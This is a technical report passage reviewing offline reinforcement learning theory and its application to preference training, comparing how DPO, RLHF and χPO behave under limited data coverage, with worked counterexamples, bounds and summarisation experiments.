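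### When good coverage is not enough

The bound for fitted value iteration contained d as well as the coverage coefficient, and for years nobody knew whether a better method could avoid such a strong requirement on the function class. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved that realisability, which requires only that the class contain the true value function, is not enough even with good global coverage. Theorists had hoped this weaker condition would suffice.

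They construct a family of problems with up to S states and two actions. The learner chooses between two candidate value functions, and this pair includes the correct value function of every policy. The density ratio never exceeds 16 for any policy. Yet for every algorithm, some of these problems require on the order of S^(1/3) samples to avoid losing a constant fraction of the attainable reward. S can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed sample size is enough for the whole family. The result holds even for problems with only three steps.

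The hard problems rely on what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage, meaning that the data include states no policy can reach. These states create spurious correlations that obscure how the reachable states behave. A second theorem shows that the required sample size is still large when the data come from a mixture of policies and so contain only reachable states, as one would expect of real logs. It grows either with a power of S or exponentially in the coverage coefficient or the horizon. Theorists can avoid the problem by assuming completeness, meaning that updating any function in the class gives another function in the class. But *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out that a richer class can violate this assumption more severely, so using a bigger network doesn't solve the problem.

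Preference training avoids part of this difficulty when it treats a whole response as one action. In a sequential problem, the learner has to infer a state's value from estimates of the values of later states, and the construction exploits that step. With a single action there are no later states, so the value is just the reward, and every label gives direct evidence about it. The policy also doesn't affect how often each prompt appears. If the class of reward models contains the true reward, ordinary supervised learning makes the error small on the data, and the inequality with C limits the error elsewhere. However, C now compares whole sequences, so it can be enormous. The sequential problem also returns in a multi-turn conversation, where the user's next message depends on the model's last response.

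### Tests with a known target policy

The distance is easiest to test in off-policy evaluation, where the target policy is known and its expected reward is estimated from data that another policy collected. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 estimators in eight environments, from small graphs to the Atari game Enduro, and obtained the true values by running each target policy 10,000 times. Its measure of mismatch is the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for any single action, raised to the power of the number of steps.

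Greater mismatch made every class of estimator less accurate. Estimators that reweight the logged rewards by density ratios generally lost more accuracy than the best of those that fit a value function directly. But the same mismatch score can come with very different errors. Voloshin and colleagues built two scenarios with identical scores, just as a ratio of 2 over ten steps and a ratio of 32 over two steps both give 1,024. Compared with a baseline of short episodes and similar policies, the estimates were 10 times less accurate when the episodes were longer and 100 times less accurate when the policies differed more at each step. A worst-case ratio can therefore rank datasets badly if they differ in more than one way.

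In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) found large errors even at very small distances. For each of six simulated control tasks, they trained a target policy online and took features from the value network learned during that training, so the features should have suited the task. They then collected a million samples from the target policy and added data from random behaviour. At least a third of the data came from the target policy, so the density ratio between the target policy and the data is at most 3. The table gives the root-mean-square error of one standard estimator, least-squares temporal difference, for two simulated walking robots.

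| Random samples added | Maximum density ratio is at most | Error, Hopper | Error, Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 1.5 | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 2 | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 3 | 16.9 | 67.8 |

The true values average about 321 for Hopper and 337 for Walker2d, so the Walker2d error rose from 4% to 20% even though the data still included every sample from the target policy. Another method, fitted Q-iteration, did worse when the added million samples came from a weaker policy. In 19 of 24 tests, its error was larger than the difference in value between the target and the weaker policy, so its estimates couldn't be used to rank the two policies reliably. Wang and colleagues used the true values to choose the best regularisation setting for these results, which a developer with only offline data could not do.

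A density ratio of 3 can't explain such failures by itself. Fitted Q-iteration uses each round's estimates to compute the next, and under some conditions every round multiplies the previous error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting by the correct density ratios would have worked well on these datasets. The experiment is strong evidence that coverage isn't sufficient for methods that build new estimates from earlier ones, but weak evidence about one-step preference training.

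### Tests that train new policies

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines policy learning rather than policy evaluation. It covers six environments and five kinds of data: random behaviour, expert behaviour, a mixture of the two, a noisy expert, and everything an online learner did while training. The researchers generated data five times for each combination of environment and data type, producing 150 datasets. They ran nine algorithms five times each on every dataset, for 6,750 runs. They measured coverage as the number of distinct state–action pairs relative to the number in the online learner's data, and quality as average reward on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

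The algorithms responded differently:

- Deep Q-networks (DQN) and two variants, which estimate the value of each action and take the highest, needed high coverage.
- Behavioural cloning, which imitates the data, needed high quality. With it, cloning was competitive with the best offline RL methods.
- Three methods that keep the policy close to the data (BCQ, CQL and CRR) did well with high coverage, high quality or moderate amounts of both.

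This pattern fits the theory fairly well. A method that treats all its estimates as accurate needs data on everything it might choose, while imitation needs data from a policy close to the best one. But the study didn't vary data quality and coverage independently, because expert data had high quality and low coverage and random data had the reverse. It also scored each run by the best policy found at any point during training, so a run that peaked early and then collapsed would still look like a success. This scoring hides the kind of failure that overoptimization produces in language models.

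*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) comes closer to a causal test because its experiments enforce coverage directly. Enforcing coverage substantially improved DQN in every environment but did not substantially improve CQL, which lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data. We would expect this difference if such pessimism reduces the need for broad coverage.

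Later results mostly favour coverage over quality. *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), on games with very large populations of players, reports a strong correlation between coverage and performance. Quality predicted performance less well, except for expert or fully random data. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reports that a factory scheduling algorithm learned effectively from random solutions, and that coverage mattered more than quality. Its explanation is specific to scheduling, where the reward tracks the final objective at every step and all solutions have the same length. It adds that neither measure shows whether a dataset has enough examples around the states that a good policy uses.

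A count of distinct state–action pairs doesn't measure how far the data is from the target policy. A random log can contain many distinct pairs but almost nothing near the best policy. These experiments therefore support the general importance of coverage more than any particular measure of distance between the target and the data.

### From logged actions to preference pairs

The inequality that bounds error under one distribution by error under another applies to preference data unchanged, with prompts and whole responses in place of states and actions. The repeated amplification of error in Wang and colleagues' experiments does not occur as long as training treats the response as one action. Counting distinct examples doesn't work for long responses, because almost every one is unique and a thousand near-paraphrases would count as a thousand different actions.

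Researchers doing preference training have the advantage of knowing the policy that produced their data, at least when the responses came from π_ref. In offline RL, researchers often have to estimate that policy, and Voloshin and colleagues found that bad estimates could make methods based on density ratios perform worse than simple direct methods.

Comparisons are weaker evidence than logged rewards. Suppose a dataset compares good responses only with other good ones and bad responses only with other bad ones. Every response could appear as often as the target requires, and the data would still never show that the good ones are better. Drawing both responses independently from μ avoids this, but a curated dataset might not. Large reward gaps are also hard to measure. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a reward advantage of 5 wins 99.3% of the time and one with an advantage of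 10 wins 99.995%, so a few dozen comparisons can't distinguish the two.

Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses is a form of behavioural cloning, and the findings on data quality apply to it most directly. DPO, like the constrained RL methods, penalises movement away from a starting policy, but its penalty depends on π_ref and not on how many comparisons support a response. The pessimistic guarantees rely on a penalty that grows where evidence is scarce, so they don't automatically apply to DPO.

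## Theorems on preference training with poor coverage

Song and colleagues apply the idea of coverage to comparisons and use it to distinguish DPO from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the two-stage online procedure described earlier. Their theorems assume that μ = π_ref and measure success by the objective J, so a policy can do badly either by giving worse responses or by moving too far from the reference.

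### Global coverage and coverage within a KL ball

Global coverage means that one constant limits the density ratio of every possible policy:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}\quad\text{for all }\pi$$

As in offline RL, the worst case is a policy that always gives the response π_ref is least likely to produce, so C_glo is 1 divided by that response's probability. If π_ref never produces some response, no finite C_glo exists. The definition doesn't include the target policy, so C_glo is the same at every β and, strictly speaking, doesn't measure target distance.

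Coverage within a KL ball is a weaker condition than global coverage. It bounds the density ratio by a constant C_KL, but only for policies whose average KL from π_ref is below some radius. C_KL never exceeds C_glo, and it stays finite even when π_ref assigns a response zero probability, because any policy that gives that response has infinite KL from π_ref and so lies outside the ball.

### A policy that fits the data and still fails

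Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail without global coverage even if it learns the reward very well on the data. Their assumption is that the implicit reward r̂ has a small mean squared error on responses from the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon,\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

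The counterexample has three responses, and π_ref never produces y₃. For example, suppose π_ref produces y₁ and y₂ half the time each, their rewards are 0.1 and 0, and β = 0.1. The target policy then has probabilities 0.73, 0.27 and 0. Suppose also that the learned policy's implicit reward is 0.01 too low for both y₁ and y₂, which makes ε only 0.0001. An error of −0.01 in the reward multiplies a probability by exp(−0.01/0.1), or 0.905, so the learned policy produces y₁ 66% of the time and y₂ 24%. The remaining 9.5% goes to y₃. Since π_ref(y₃) = 0, the KL divergence is infinite and J is −∞.

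The learned policy fits the comparisons perfectly because its errors on y₁ and y₂ are equal. The gap between y₁ and y₂ is therefore exactly right, and the policy's DPO loss is the same as the target's. Song and colleagues also assume that the implicit reward has nearly the right level, which can't be learned from comparisons alone. Without that assumption, y₃ could take 99% of the probability, as in the IPO example near the start of this report. Earlier counterexamples relied on very large reward errors or on unbounded rewards, but this counterexample needs neither. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, even when training finds an exact minimum of the expected loss.

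The KL is infinite only if π_ref(y₃) is exactly zero. If π_ref(y₃) is 10⁻¹² instead, and y₃ has reward 0, the KL is about 2.4 nats and J falls from 0.06 to −0.18, which is still worse than the reference policy's 0.05. But the average reward falls only from 0.073 to 0.066, so almost all of the drop in J comes from the KL penalty. A tester who looked only at response quality would barely notice the change, unless y₃ were harmful.

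### The bounds for DPO and RLHF

With global coverage, the same assumption about accuracy is enough for a guarantee. Song and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*_\beta)-J(\hat\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*_\beta)-J(\hat\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})=O\big(C_{\mathrm{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

The second bound requires a reward model whose scores stay between −R′ and R′, and the KL ball in it has radius 2R′/β.

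Both proofs follow the same steps. The learned policy maximises reward minus penalty as r̂ scores it, so by that score it does at least as well as the target. Using this fact cancels the KL terms and leaves

$$J(\pi^*_\beta)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi^*_\beta,\;y_2\sim\hat\pi}\big[\Delta(y_1,y_2)\big],\qquad \Delta=\big(r^*(y_1)-r^*(y_2)\big)-\big(\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2)\big)$$

Δ is the error in the learned gap between two responses. Its average is at most the square root of the average of Δ². The difficulty is that y₁ comes from the target and y₂ from the learned policy, while ε describes errors on responses from π_ref. The change of measure deals with this by reweighting pairs from π_ref:

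$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi^*_\beta,\;y_2\sim\hat\pi}[\Delta^2]=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}\cdot\frac{\hat\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\Delta^2\right]\le C^2\cdot 2\varepsilon$$

Taking the square root gives C√(2ε). For DPO, C has to be C_glo because nothing restricts π̂.

For RLHF, a short lemma restricts it. The policy could have stayed at π_ref and paid no penalty, so the penalty it accepts can't exceed the reward it gains according to the reward model. That gain is at most 2R′, and therefore

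$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

Developers routinely clip or normalise reward model scores, so it is realistic to assume that r̂ is bounded. DPO's implicit reward is not naturally bounded, which is why Song and colleagues propose adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh samples.

Bounded scores also limit how much RLHF can raise the probability of any single response. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, RLHF can multiply a response's odds by at most e²⁰, or about 485 million. If y₃ has probability 10⁻¹² under π_ref, RLHF can raise it to at most 0.05%, whereas DPO's policy gives it 9.5% in the counterexample. But if y₃ starts at 10⁻⁶, RLHF can raise it to 99.8%. RLHF's advantage over DPO in these theorems is therefore large for responses that π_ref essentially never gives, but it can vanish for responses that are merely rare.

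### What the bounds say about target distance

The change of measure multiplies two density ratios, one for the target policy and one for the learned policy, so a small distance between the target policy and the offline data doesn't guarantee a small bound. A developer could in principle estimate the target's ratio before training, but the learned policy's ratio exists only after training.

A milder version of a construction in the appendix of Song and colleagues' paper shows that training can fail badly even when target distance is very small. Suppose π_ref gives one bad response, with reward −1, once in 10,000 samples, and every other response has reward 0. At β = 0.1 the target avoids the bad response and otherwise matches π_ref, so its coverage coefficient is about 1.0001, close to the minimum of 1. Now suppose the reward model mistakenly scores the bad response +1 and scores every other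 response correctly. Its mean squared error is only 0.0004, but the policy that maximises this reward at the same β gives the bad response 69% of the time. DPO would end at the same policy if its implicit rewards had the same gaps.

Pessimism is the standard way to remove the learned policy's ratio from the bound. Song and colleagues note that earlier work does this for preference data, but with an algorithm that requires too much computation for language models. They conjecture that ordinary RLHF needs more than coverage of the target policy.

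The bounds are also far too loose for forecasting. In the version of the counterexample where π_ref(y₃) is 10⁻¹², C_glo is 10¹² and the bound on the loss in J is about 14 billion, while the actual loss is 0.24. If another dataset had a C_glo of 10¹⁰, its bound would be 100 times smaller but just as uninformative. Global coverage doesn't guarantee a small ε either. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) argues that DPO can learn a misaligned reward despite global coverage.

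### Unlimited data with gaps

One might hope that enough comparisons would settle the matter. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, show that they don't if the source of the data leaves out responses. Their lemma concerns DPO's expected loss, which is the loss with infinitely many comparisons. At its minimum, any two responses y₁ and y₂ that the data cover satisfy

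$$\frac{\hat\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*_\beta(y_2\mid x)}$$

As in the earlier IPO example, these ratios do not determine the total probability of the covered responses. Xiong and colleagues conclude that DPO is guaranteed to reach the target only if the data source gives positive probability to every response the target can give.

This condition concerns only the target's responses, whereas Song and colleagues require coverage of every policy. The conditions differ because Xiong and colleagues consider only policies that give nonzero probability to the same responses as π_ref, which excludes the policy in Song and colleagues' counterexample.

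Both results depend on whether a probability is exactly zero. Language models compute probabilities with a softmax, which gives every response some positive probability, so infinite data sampled from π_ref would cover every response (unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens). Real datasets often contain two responses per prompt, so they omit almost all possible responses. To learn anything about these datasets, we need theorems in which the size of the density ratio matters.

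### Lower bounds for every offline method

A lower bound is a level of error that no method can beat on the hardest problem in some family. Foster and colleagues' bound, described earlier, concerns how many samples a learner needs to find a good response at all. Kim and colleagues study how quickly the error shrinks after that.

Their family of problems has one prompt and d possible responses. The target spreads its probability almost evenly, while the starting policy strongly favours one response and makes the others about e^R times less likely. The learner sees n comparisons of responses from the starting policy and may use any method it likes. For some target in the family, ignoring constant factors,

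$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big]\gtrsim\min\left(\frac{C}{n},\;\frac{1}{d^2}\right)$$

Here C is the feature-based coverage coefficient for the worst starting policy whose parameters are within distance R of the target's. It's roughly e^R, so R = 10 gives about 22,000. A million pairs would then compare each rare response with the common one only about 90 times. Once n is large enough for the first term to apply, doubling C doubles the comparisons needed for the same error. An online learner can avoid this rate by changing the policy it samples from.

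The bound applies to both DPO and pessimistic methods, so it reflects a lack of information in the data rather than a flaw in one loss function. But the problem is contrived because it requires a concentrated policy to become nearly uniform, while preference training usually starts from a varied policy and concentrates it on good responses.

Two further papers study learning from numerical rewards with a KL penalty, again with data from π_ref. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, prove that a pessimistic method needs coverage of the target policy only. They also prove that no method can avoid a factor equal to the target's maximum density ratio C* and still have its loss in J shrink in proportion to 1/n. They extend the analysis to comparisons. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal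 Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, then find almost the exact rate for a problem with S prompts and A responses, where the learner has to estimate each reward separately. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable worst-case loss in J is

$$\frac{SAC^*}{\beta n}\;\;\text{if }\beta\ge\sqrt{\frac{SAC^*}{n}},\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{SAC^*}{n}}\;\;\text{otherwise}$$

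For instance, if SAC* is 100,000 and n is 10 million, the switch between the two formulas occurs at β = 0.1. The loss is on the order of 0.01 at β = 1 and 0.1 at β = 0.1 or below. Doubling C* doubles the loss when β is large and raises it by about 41% when β is small.

Of these theorems, this one comes closest to showing that target distance sets the difficulty of a problem. But it describes only the hardest problem at a given distance, and two real datasets with the same C* could differ greatly in difficulty. The formula also gives no useful number for text, because it includes the factor SA and A is extremely large. The matching upper bound applies to a pessimistic method, and DPO is not pessimistic. Ji and colleagues also list an earlier guarantee for comparisons that needs no pessimism and has no coverage coefficient, but it contains a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β =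 0.1.

### How DPO can find a response the data lack

The counterexample of Song and colleagues treats y₃ as unrelated to y₁ and y₂. Their other three-response example adds features, which let DPO correctly find the best response even though it is missing from the data. The features of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), so y₂ lies halfway between the other two. The reward is the sum of the two features weighted by 1 and 10, which gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights as 10 and 1, but that would make y₃ the worst response, and its argument needs y₃ to be the best.) The reference policy gives each response a third of the time, and the data compare only y₁ and y₂.

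With enough comparisons, DPO learns a reward that is 4.5 higher for y₂ than for y₁. Moving from y₁ to y₂ changes the features by (−½, ½), and moving from y₂ to y₃ changes them by the same amount, so a linear reward must be another 4.5 higher for y₃. At β = 1, the resulting policy produces y₃ 98.9% of the time, y₂ 1.1% and y₁ 0.01%. Both responses in the data, including the preferred one, have lost probability, as they should.

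The target is infinitely far from the data when measured by density ratios, because the data never contain y₃. The feature-based coefficient, however, is at most 4 for any policy in this example. The bound is 4 because the step from y₁ to y₃ is twice as long as the step measured in the data, so any error in the learned gap doubles and its square quadruples. Distance between response distributions can therefore greatly overstate the danger when the model generalises correctly.

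Song and colleagues checked both cases in small simulations. In one, they gave 100 responses random 16-dimensional features, made the reward linear in those features, and generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the responses, leaving out the best one. Under both DPO and an online method, the preferred responses became less likely on average and the unseen best response became more likely. In the other simulation, 500 responses had no features in common and the data covered half of them. DPO again raised the average probability of the unseen responses, but the data gave no information about which of them were good.

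Language models lie somewhere between these cases. A model that has learned to prefer polite answers in a thousand situations will probably be polite in a new one, even with wording that appears nowhere in the dataset. It is much less certain that the model has also learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and a density ratio can't distinguish these two kinds of generalization.

### Whether training reaches the bad policies

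The counterexample and the lemma prove that a bad policy can fit the data, but not that training will produce one. Training starts at π_ref and moves in small steps, so it reaches only some of the policies that fit the data.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse these steps under the simplifying assumption that changing one response's score leaves the other scores alone. With β = 1, the probability of response y_i changes during one pass through the data by approximately

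$$\Delta\pi(y_i)=\gamma\,\pi(y_i)\Big(w_i-\sum_j w_j\,\pi(y_j)\Big)$$

where γ depends on the learning rate and w_i is the net push that the comparisons give to y_i. The change is proportional to π(y_i), so a response that starts at zero stays at zero. Gradient training from π_ref would therefore never arrive at Song and colleagues' policy with infinite KL.

A softmax never produces an exact zero, so the formula's implication for rare responses is more useful. Every response outside the data has w_i = 0, so the formula changes all of their probabilities by the same factor. If y₃ starts at 10⁻¹² and another unseen response starts at 10⁻³, the second stays a billion times more likely. When the responses in the data lose probability, most of it goes to unseen responses that were already fairly likely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly finds that a single DPO update can move probability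 to other outputs, particularly those with high initial probability. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also observes a shift towards responses outside the data when preferred and dispreferred responses together lose probability.

The simplifying assumption is a serious one because the scores in a real network move together. This is how DPO finds y₃ in the example with features, and it could also raise the score of a rare bad response along with those of preferred responses that resemble it. Even for unrelated responses, the evidence conflicts. Ma and colleagues' formula implies that, starting from equal probabilities, unseen responses should lose probability during training, but their average probability rose in Song and colleagues' second simulation. The outcome probably depends on details of the model and the optimiser.

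Ma and colleagues also tested DPO on a small problem with 20 prompts and 20 responses, removing randomly chosen prompt–response pairs from the training data. DPO's average reward was 4.28 with nothing removed, 3.98 with 20% removed and 4.71 with 40% removed. They saw no clear problem with unseen responses. At 40%, the best response would be missing for about eight of the 20 prompts, so if missing the best response had a strong effect, it should have been visible. But each prompt still had about 12 responses in the data, often including some close to the best one, and a preference dataset for a language model covers a far smaller share of the possible responses.

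## Why a KL penalty does not secure coverage

Developers rely on the KL penalty to keep a policy near responses that the data cover. But the KL can be small even when the density ratio is enormous, as shown earlier, and Huang and colleagues use this weakness to explain overoptimization. They argue that much of the failure of offline training comes from methods like DPO using the data badly, rather than from the data lacking the necessary information. Their alternative, χ²-preference optimization or χPO, is DPO with a stronger penalty. Their analysis assumes that the data come from π_ref and that rewards range from 0 to R.

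### How far a learned reward can be trusted

A reward learned from comparisons is accurate on average for pairs of responses like those in the data. As before, let Δ(y₁,y₂) be the error in the learned reward gap between two responses, and let ε² now stand for the average of Δ² when both responses come from π_ref. To judge another policy π, compare its responses with those of π_ref. The average error is then

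$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi,\;y_2\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}|\Delta|=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\,|\Delta|\right]\le\sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\varepsilon=\sqrt{1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\;\varepsilon$$

The equality reweights the pairs, and the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the average of a product in terms of the average squares of its factors. The published lemma has an extra constant that comes from clipping the rewards, and its informal version has 1 + D_χ² under the root, which differs by at most a constant factor. This bound has one density ratio instead of the product of two in Song and colleagues' bound, because y₂ comes from π_ref.

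KL has no such relation to the error. Consider two policies that are both 6.2 nats from π_ref. Half the time, Policy A gives a response that π_ref gives once in a million samples, and otherwise it imitates π_ref. Policy B always gives a response that π_ref gives once in 500. The coverage coefficient is 250,000 for A and 500 for B. If ε is 0.0014, the average error can be as high as 0.71 under A but at most 0.03 under B. An error near the limit for A is plausible. A reward model that overrates the rare response by 1 and is otherwise perfect has this ε, and its average error under A is 0.5.

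Under that reward model, A would also look better than π_ref, even after the KL penalty. At β = 0.05, moving from π_ref to A adds a KL penalty of 0.31 but raises the apparent reward by 0.5. A χ² penalty with the same β would be about 6,250.

### The χPO loss

χPO aims at the policy that maximises the average reward minus β times the sum of the χ² divergence and the KL divergence from π_ref. The derivation that gave DPO its implicit reward works here too, with a different link function φ between density ratios and rewards:

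$$r^*(x,y)=\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+\text{a constant for each prompt},\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z$$

In DPO, φ(z) is just log z. Substituting the new link into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\mathrm{PO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\!\left[\beta\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right)-\beta\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]\right)\right]$$

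where the clip keeps the difference between −2R and 2R. The logarithm has to stay in φ for a technical reason. With a χ² penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula can't recover their rewards. The KL term prevents this, and its weight can be arbitrarily small without weakening the guarantee.

Under the KL penalty, the target policy can multiply a response's probability by up to exp(R/β), whereas χPO's mixed penalty limits the factor to about 1 + R/β. Suppose R = 1 and the best response is very rare, while all others have reward 0. At β = 0.1, that response becomes about 22,000 times more likely under KL and 8.8 times more likely under χPO. At β = 0.05, the factors are about 485 million and 18.

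This protection also suppresses rare good responses, because the penalty treats them the same as rare bad ones. For the one-in-10,000 response near the start of this report, χPO's target at β = 0.1 has a probability of 0.09%, compared with 69% for the KL target. β would have to fall to about 0.00014 for χPO to reach 69%. χPO thus reduces target distance largely by choosing a target that offers a smaller improvement.

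### A safe response that DPO misses

Huang and colleagues compare the two methods on a problem with one prompt, four responses and n comparisons. The learner knows that either r₁ or r₂ is the correct reward function.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | Value at n = 10 | Reward under r₁ | Reward under r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₀ | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y₁ | 1/(2n) | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| y₂ | 1/(2n) | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
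| y₃ | (n−2)/(2n) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose r₁ is correct, so y₁ is the best response. Ten comparisons contain 20 responses, and there is a 12% chance that none of them is y₁ or y₂. The two reward functions then fit the data equally well, and no method can determine which is right. A larger n doesn't help, because y₁ becomes rarer as fast as the dataset grows and still appears once on average. A policy that always gives y₁ has a coverage coefficient of 2n, or 20 here. One that always gives y₀ has a coefficient of 2 and earns 0.5 under either function.

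Suppose the learner breaks the tie the wrong way and adopts r₂. DPO and χPO turn this mistaken reward into different policies. For n = 10, the formulas give the following results, where y₂ is the response the learner wrongly thinks is best.

| β | DPO: y₀ | DPO: y₂ | DPO: true reward | χPO: y₀ | χPO: y₂ | χPO: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 17% | 0.33 | 59% | 9% | 0.33 |
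| 0.217 | 48% | 48% | 0.24 | 69% | 15% | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 94% | 0.03 | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 55% | 45% | 0.28 |

The reference policy earns 0.30. DPO gives y₀ and y₂ equal probability at β = 1/(2 log n), which is 0.217 for n = 10, and below that value y₂ quickly gains most of the probability. At β = 0.1, DPO shows catastrophic likelihood displacement, because both responses in the data, y₀ and y₃, are less likely than under π_ref, and the probability has moved to y₂, which the data don't contain. χPO raises the probability of y₀ at every β in the table, though at β = 0.05 it too earns slightly less than the reference.

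A larger β helps DPO a surprising amount. With the best β for each method, DPO gets a reward of about 0.34 and χPO about 0.37. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.11, DPO would give the safe response 98% of the time even with the wrong reward function. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt on which y₀ is only slightly better than the other responses, so a large β loses too much reward there. No β then works well for both prompts. With a probability of at least 6%, DPO's reward is lower than the reward from always giving y₀ by at least about 0.04/log n, while χPO's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n. Halving 1/log n requires squaring the amount of data, so DPO's rate is far worse, but the lower bound on its shortfall is only 0.003 at n = 1 million.

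### The guarantee and its limits

χPO's general guarantee compares the learned policy π̂ with any other policy π. Ignoring constant factors, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^*]\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\varepsilon+\beta\,C^{\pi}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta},\qquad \varepsilon^2\lesssim R^2e^{4R}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The first term comes from reward errors on the responses of π. The second is the reward that the penalty gives up by holding the policy back. The third is what remains of overoptimization.

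The coverage coefficient of π̂ doesn't appear in the bound because of the χ² penalty. By the lemma, reward errors can make π̂ look better than it is by up to √C^π̂ · ε. The penalty subtracts at least βC^π̂/2, apart from a constant, and the difference is never more than ε²/(2β), however large C^π̂ is. A KL penalty can't cancel the error like this, because C^π̂ can be huge when the KL divergence is small. The χ² penalty provides the pessimism of offline RL without separately counting how often each response appears.

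The bound holds for every π at once, including π_ref, which has a coverage coefficient of 1. With enough data and a suitable β, χPO therefore shouldn't end up much worse than π_ref, its starting point. If the best policy is far from the data, χPO will probably miss a possible improvement rather than deteriorate. DPO has no such guarantee and can deteriorate even when a good policy is close to the data.

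The best β is about ε/√C^π, which the developer doesn't know. If C^π is 100 and ε is 0.01, then β = 0.001 makes each of the three terms 0.1. If the developer instead sets β equal to ε, the second term is 1, which is as large as the reward range when R = 1. The factor e^{4R} is another obstacle. Raising R from 1 to 3 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same ε by about 27,000. Huang and colleagues consider the exponential factor intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. They also prove that a guarantee of this kind is impossible for general preferences, which need not come from hidden scores.

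### Summarisation with a weak penalty

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the Reddit summarization task with the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. On 512 prompts, GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with those in the fine-tuning dataset. The table gives average win rates over three random seeds, with standard errors.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 ± 2.1% | 56.5 ± 1.3% |
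| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 ± 0.8% | 56.1 ± 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 ± 0.7% | 48.0 ± 1.6% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 ± 3.9% | 50.6 ± 1.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 ± 1.5% | 52.8 ± 2.3% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 ± 0.2% | 51.6 ± 0.8% |

The methods are indistinguishable at a standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass. χPO degrades less than the others with a small β or long training, although it also lost eight points between two and four passes at β = 0.05.

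The experiment varied β and the length of training but did not measure target distance. A smaller β does move DPO's target further from the data, so the theory would predict the collapse at β = 0.005. But the decline with longer training needs another explanation. Between one and four passes at β = 0.05, DPO's win rate dropped by almost 18 points while the dataset, the reference policy and the target stayed the same. Target distance might limit how bad the policy can eventually get, but a developer can't use it to decide when to stop training.

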